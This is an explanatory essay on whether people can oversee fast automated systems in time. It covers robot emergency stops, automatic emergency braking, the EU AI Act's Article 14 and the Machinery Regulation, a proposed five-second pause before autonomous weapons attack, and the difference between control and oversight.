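Factory robots also have emergency-stop buttons, which many countries require by law on dangerous machines. Pressing the button rarely stops the robot in time to prevent a collision. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s towards someone who is standing still with a button within reach. If they take 1.5 s to press it, as long as a surprised driver takes to brake, the robot travels 1.8 m before it stops. If they first have to walk 3 m to the button, it travels about 3.7 m. Someone the robot has already pinned may not be able to reach the button.

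Safety standards therefore treat the button as a supplement to other protection, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The button is more useful when a fault develops slowly, such as when a gripper starts to drop parts. A coworker can also press it to keep a robot from pushing harder against a trapped person, though the brakes may then hold the arm in place.

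People have a better chance of stopping a robot in time when they are programming it from close by. The standard limits the robot's reduced speed in this mode to 0.25 m/s, so it moves less than 40 cm in 1.5 s. The programmer also doesn't have to find a button, because they hold a switch that stops the robot if they let go or squeeze it hard, as they might in a panic.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

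The simplest emergency stop cuts the power immediately. On a fixed arm, brakes that engage when power is lost then hold the joints still. But a magnet or gripper that needs power to hold its load will drop it, and an object falling from 1 m reaches the floor in 0.45 s. Designers can use a gripper that stays closed without power, but they also have to consider springs and compressed air, which can move parts after the power is off. The 2025 standard requires robot arms to hold a safe position in a power failure and covers the risks from gravity and stored energy.

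A walking robot falls over if it loses power. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a test cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot picks up and moves small cubes. When someone crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, the robot receives a radio signal to stop walking and stand still with its power on.

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The signal enters the safety controller | 4 to 10 ms |
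| The controller processes it | 15 to 40 ms |
| The radio message reaches the robot | Usually 30 to 39 ms, at most 192 ms |
| The robot's computer handles the message | 5 to 20 ms |
| The robot comes to a balanced halt | 300 to 1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 s, but that figure corresponds to the usual radio delay. With the full 192 ms delay, the total is 1.27 s. They cut the connection in various ways in 12 tests, and the robot stopped without falling every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 s. A person walks about 2 m in 1.27 s, which is more than the shorter side of the 3 m by 1.5 m cell. This distance does not allow for reach or for the robot walking towards the person.

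Stopping more abruptly might make the robot fall. If the signal comes while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The distance therefore has to allow for a signal that comes at the worst moment in the robot's stride.

A fall is also hard to rule out. The paper uses a conventional Siemens emergency stop for comparison, in which two switches cut the power and the estimated rate of dangerous failures is about one in 700 million hours. In the humanoid, balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has established how often it fails. The software also has to keep working after the stop, whereas a fixed arm stays in place without power or software.

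Three of the Siemens researchers also helped train a neural network that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely, so that the robot can begin to stop before it is too late. Ding and colleagues think this could reduce the risk, but the network gives a probability, not the guarantee that safety certification requires. For now they recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and adding physical protection against falls. A barrier, for instance, would have to stand far enough away that the robot could not fall across it onto someone.

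## What laws and proposals require when there is no time to review

The company that installs a factory robot has to show that the robot will stop in time without anyone's help. Laws on AI more often rely on a person who watches the system and can step in, but they rarely specify how many seconds that person will have.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and policing and some AI safety components in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand, override and stop it.

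Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit and generally does not require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. The exception is AI that identifies people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. For other systems, oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context in which it is used.

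These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products, but the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 after industry and member states raised concerns, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. In most cases, a design already on sale by then can stay on sale until its maker changes it significantly.

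### Article 14 and emergency braking

Article 14 will not apply directly to automatic emergency braking (AEB), because the EU plans to put matching requirements for vehicle safety into separate product laws. AEB is still a useful test of what those laws could require. A car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road must start braking about 1.4 s before it would hit a stopped car, and a surprised driver needs about 1.5 s to respond.

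| What the person must be able to do | Before the drive | In the last 1.4 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system's limits, monitor it and notice faults | Partly, from the manual and warning lamps | No |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Yes | Too late to matter |
| Interpret its output correctly | Yes, by learning what the alerts mean | No, the car is already braking |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Yes, by switching it off | Override only, after about 1.5 s |
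| Stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Yes, while parked | No, releasing the brakes leaves the car moving |

A driver could therefore meet most of these duties in advance but almost none during the emergency. European vehicle law already takes this approach. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires AEB that the driver can override. The driver can also switch it off, but only through a sequence of actions, and it comes back on each time the car starts. The American standard, FMVSS 127, forbids a dedicated off switch.

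An override is most useful when the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. In the earlier example of a car that brakes to a stop from 20 m/s for a shadow, a second car 20 m behind hits it at about 8 m/s. If the first driver overrides the braking after 1.5 s, when the car has slowed to 9.5 m/s, and holds that speed, the second car can slow to match it with about 7 m to spare. But if the obstacle is real, the same override causes a crash at 9.5 m/s that the automatic braking would have prevented.

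It is also unclear who would be responsible for overseeing the system in a private car. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a legal talk in which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden explained that the AI Act does not require private users to carry out oversight. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign the job to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the same rules applied to AEB, a delivery company would have to appoint an overseer for its vans and a family with the same model would not, although neither driver would have more than 1.4 s to intervene.

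### Supervisors for autonomous machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027 and covers autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors and warehouse vehicles. Where relevant, these machines must have a "supervisory function", a remote link that lets a supervisor receive information and give a few orders.

The supervisor can stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position, but only when they can see its movements and working area, directly or on a screen. The supervisory function must also alert them to dangers that need their attention, and the machine must not operate when that function is inactive.

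Suppose a driverless tractor is moving at 3 m/s towards a person 10 m away and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 2.25 m to stop, so it must start braking within about 2.6 s. A supervisor who is watching it might respond in 1.5 s, and the picture and the command take another 0.3 s to cross the network, so the tractor would start braking with 0.8 s to spare. If the supervisor is looking at another machine and takes 2 s to switch screens, the tractor would start braking 1.2 s too late.

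The regulation requires an autonomous machine's control system to perform the essential safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders. The machine must also work inside a protected zone or be able to detect people and obstacles nearby. Supervisors are not expected to watch constantly, so the remote stop is mainly for slower problems, such as a tractor that keeps returning to the wrong part of a field. Emergency-stop buttons on factory robots serve much the same purpose.

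Since the 2026 amendment, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission could include a requirement that manufacturers state how quickly a supervisor has to respond to each kind of alert.

### Five seconds before a lethal decision

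The US military's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify how much time that takes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a minimum. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to attack and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles.

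The default delay would be five seconds. Commanders could waive it when operations required, and the armed forces could demand a longer one where many civilians were nearby. The rule would not apply to systems that intercept incoming projectiles. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 m away at 200 m/s arrives in half a second, so a tank's defences can't wait for approval. An attack boat travelling at 20 m/s covers only 100 m in five seconds, so the delay may matter little to a ship that detected it several kilometres away.

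ARI bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. It reports that people need at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of the situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. For an upper limit, it cites combat research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made targets much harder to identify.

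Neither comparison fits well. A driver who looks up can see the road, but a weapons officer sees a conclusion that software has drawn from satellite images and intercepted signals. The ten-second result is about outdated information. An officer whose display keeps updating during a ten-second wait does not have that problem, so the result is a weak reason to keep the pause short.

A short pause may also produce approval without judgement. ARI describes a naval officer whose screen shows an approaching attack boat with a confidence score of 94%. She has time to read the score, but not to find out what explains the other 6% or whether the signals came from the boat in the picture. A five-second pause would probably not be enough either. She could comply with the rule by watching a countdown before each approval, and could approve 720 recommendations an hour if they kept coming.

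ARI answers that five seconds is only a minimum. It argues that better displays and training cannot help an officer who has no time to think, and that a guaranteed pause would at least give those measures a chance to work. This is a reasonable argument for some minimum, but it does not show that five seconds is enough.

ARI's main historical example is a British Tornado jet that an American Patriot missile battery shot down in 2003, killing both crew members. The operator had less than ten seconds, and ARI concedes that a five-second rule alone would not have solved the problem. The rule might not have applied, because it exempts projectiles and the Patriot had misclassified the jet as an incoming missile.

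### Judgement before and after the emergency

When an emergency leaves too little time for judgement, people have to exercise it before or afterwards. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which laws often treat as the same thing. Control prevents failures, through limits that people set in advance or through action while the system is running. Oversight consists mainly of policy decisions and later review, which can uncover failures, repair damage and give companies a reason to prevent further failures. People can also oversee a system while it runs, but this prevents harm only if it leads to control.

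In a car with automatic emergency braking, the rule that determines when to brake is a form of control. The driver's override is also control, but it often comes too late. A regulator that studies crash reports and seeks a recall is exercising oversight.

Manheim and Homewood use fuel injection in a car engine as an example of a process too fast for anyone to oversee as it happens. Engineers set its limits in advance, and the controller enforces them. Likewise, human judgement about AEB and a robot's protective stop belongs mainly in the design. Engineers and regulators can spend months deciding how early a car should brake and how many false alarms to accept, then revise those choices after studying how the cars perform on the road.

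However, people can also make bad decisions when they have plenty of time, as Uber's engineers did when they chose the one-second pause. A design mistake affects more cars than a driver's mistake, because every car that runs the software has it.

Manheim and Homewood are optimistic about oversight only for narrow, well-understood systems. They doubt that control and oversight will be enough for more general AI in unpredictable settings. They want developers to document how each form of supervision could fail and when someone will review it, because having a person present does not prove that supervision is meaningful.

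More time does not guarantee a useful review. People who check AI-written changes to a complex program often can't tell what the changes will do, even though the changes don't have to be made right away.

### Whether a person must keep a veto

The case for a real-time veto is that designers cannot foresee everything. An officer may know that a friendly boat is in the area, or a driver may see that what the software detected as an obstacle is a plastic bag. For weapons there is also a moral argument, as ARI wants people to remain the ones who wage war and regards lethal force without time for thought as "a machine action ratified by humans".

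Critics reply that a person who can't act in time has no real veto but may still be blamed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they can't prevent. They cite M. C. Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", in which a person absorbs the blame for a system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

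The operator in Tempe is only a partial example, because she would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching the road. A clearer example would be a driver who crashes after receiving a takeover request half a second before the car leaves its lane. UN Regulation 157 avoids this by requiring the car to handle sudden hazards itself.

In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that effective overseers need enough control over the system, enough knowledge of the situation and suitable intentions. They also argued that anyone who meets these conditions is morally responsible, and that nobody can be an effective overseer without being responsible. If they are right, a company cannot call someone an effective safeguard while denying them the time or information they need to be responsible.

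Gaube and colleagues turn similar ideas into practical conditions for oversight. The table applies these conditions to a driver, to ARI's naval officer and to people who make decisions outside the emergency.

| Condition | Driver with AEB, 1.4 s | Naval officer, 5 s | Engineers and regulators, months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the right information | Yes, if watching the road | Has the score but not the evidence behind it | Only if companies collect and share it |
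| Notices and interprets it | Too late | Probably not | Often |
| Has the authority and skill to act | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Can still intervene | Only after braking has begun | Yes | Only to prevent later cases |

Judged by these conditions, the driver's veto fails mainly because there is too little time. The officer's fails mainly because the officer has too little information, so showing where the evidence conflicts might help more than allowing a sixth second to decide. Relying on engineers and regulators also has a weakness, because outsiders often lack the data to judge a system. For example, driverless-taxi companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their cars need help.

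Researchers developed the framework through discussions and tried it on four worked examples. It can show that a veto lacks a necessary condition, but not how much harm a veto prevents when all the conditions are met.

Air traffic control, one of the examples, suggests that the two positions can be compatible. AI can predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, which usually gives controllers enough time for a real veto over its recommendations. Gaube and colleagues warn, however, that heavy workloads and unclear responsibilities could still undermine that veto. In the last half minute before a possible collision, pilots have to follow TCAS instead of the controller.

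The standards being developed for the AI Act could require developers to make the same distinction. Developers would have to compare the time available for each action they expect a person to take with the time the person needs, as nuclear engineers already do. If the person needed more time than was available, the developer could not count them as a safeguard and would have to automate the response or restrict the system's use. If the same test were applied to weapons, a tank could intercept a grenade without approval, but five seconds and a confidence score would not count as sufficient protection against a mistaken attack.
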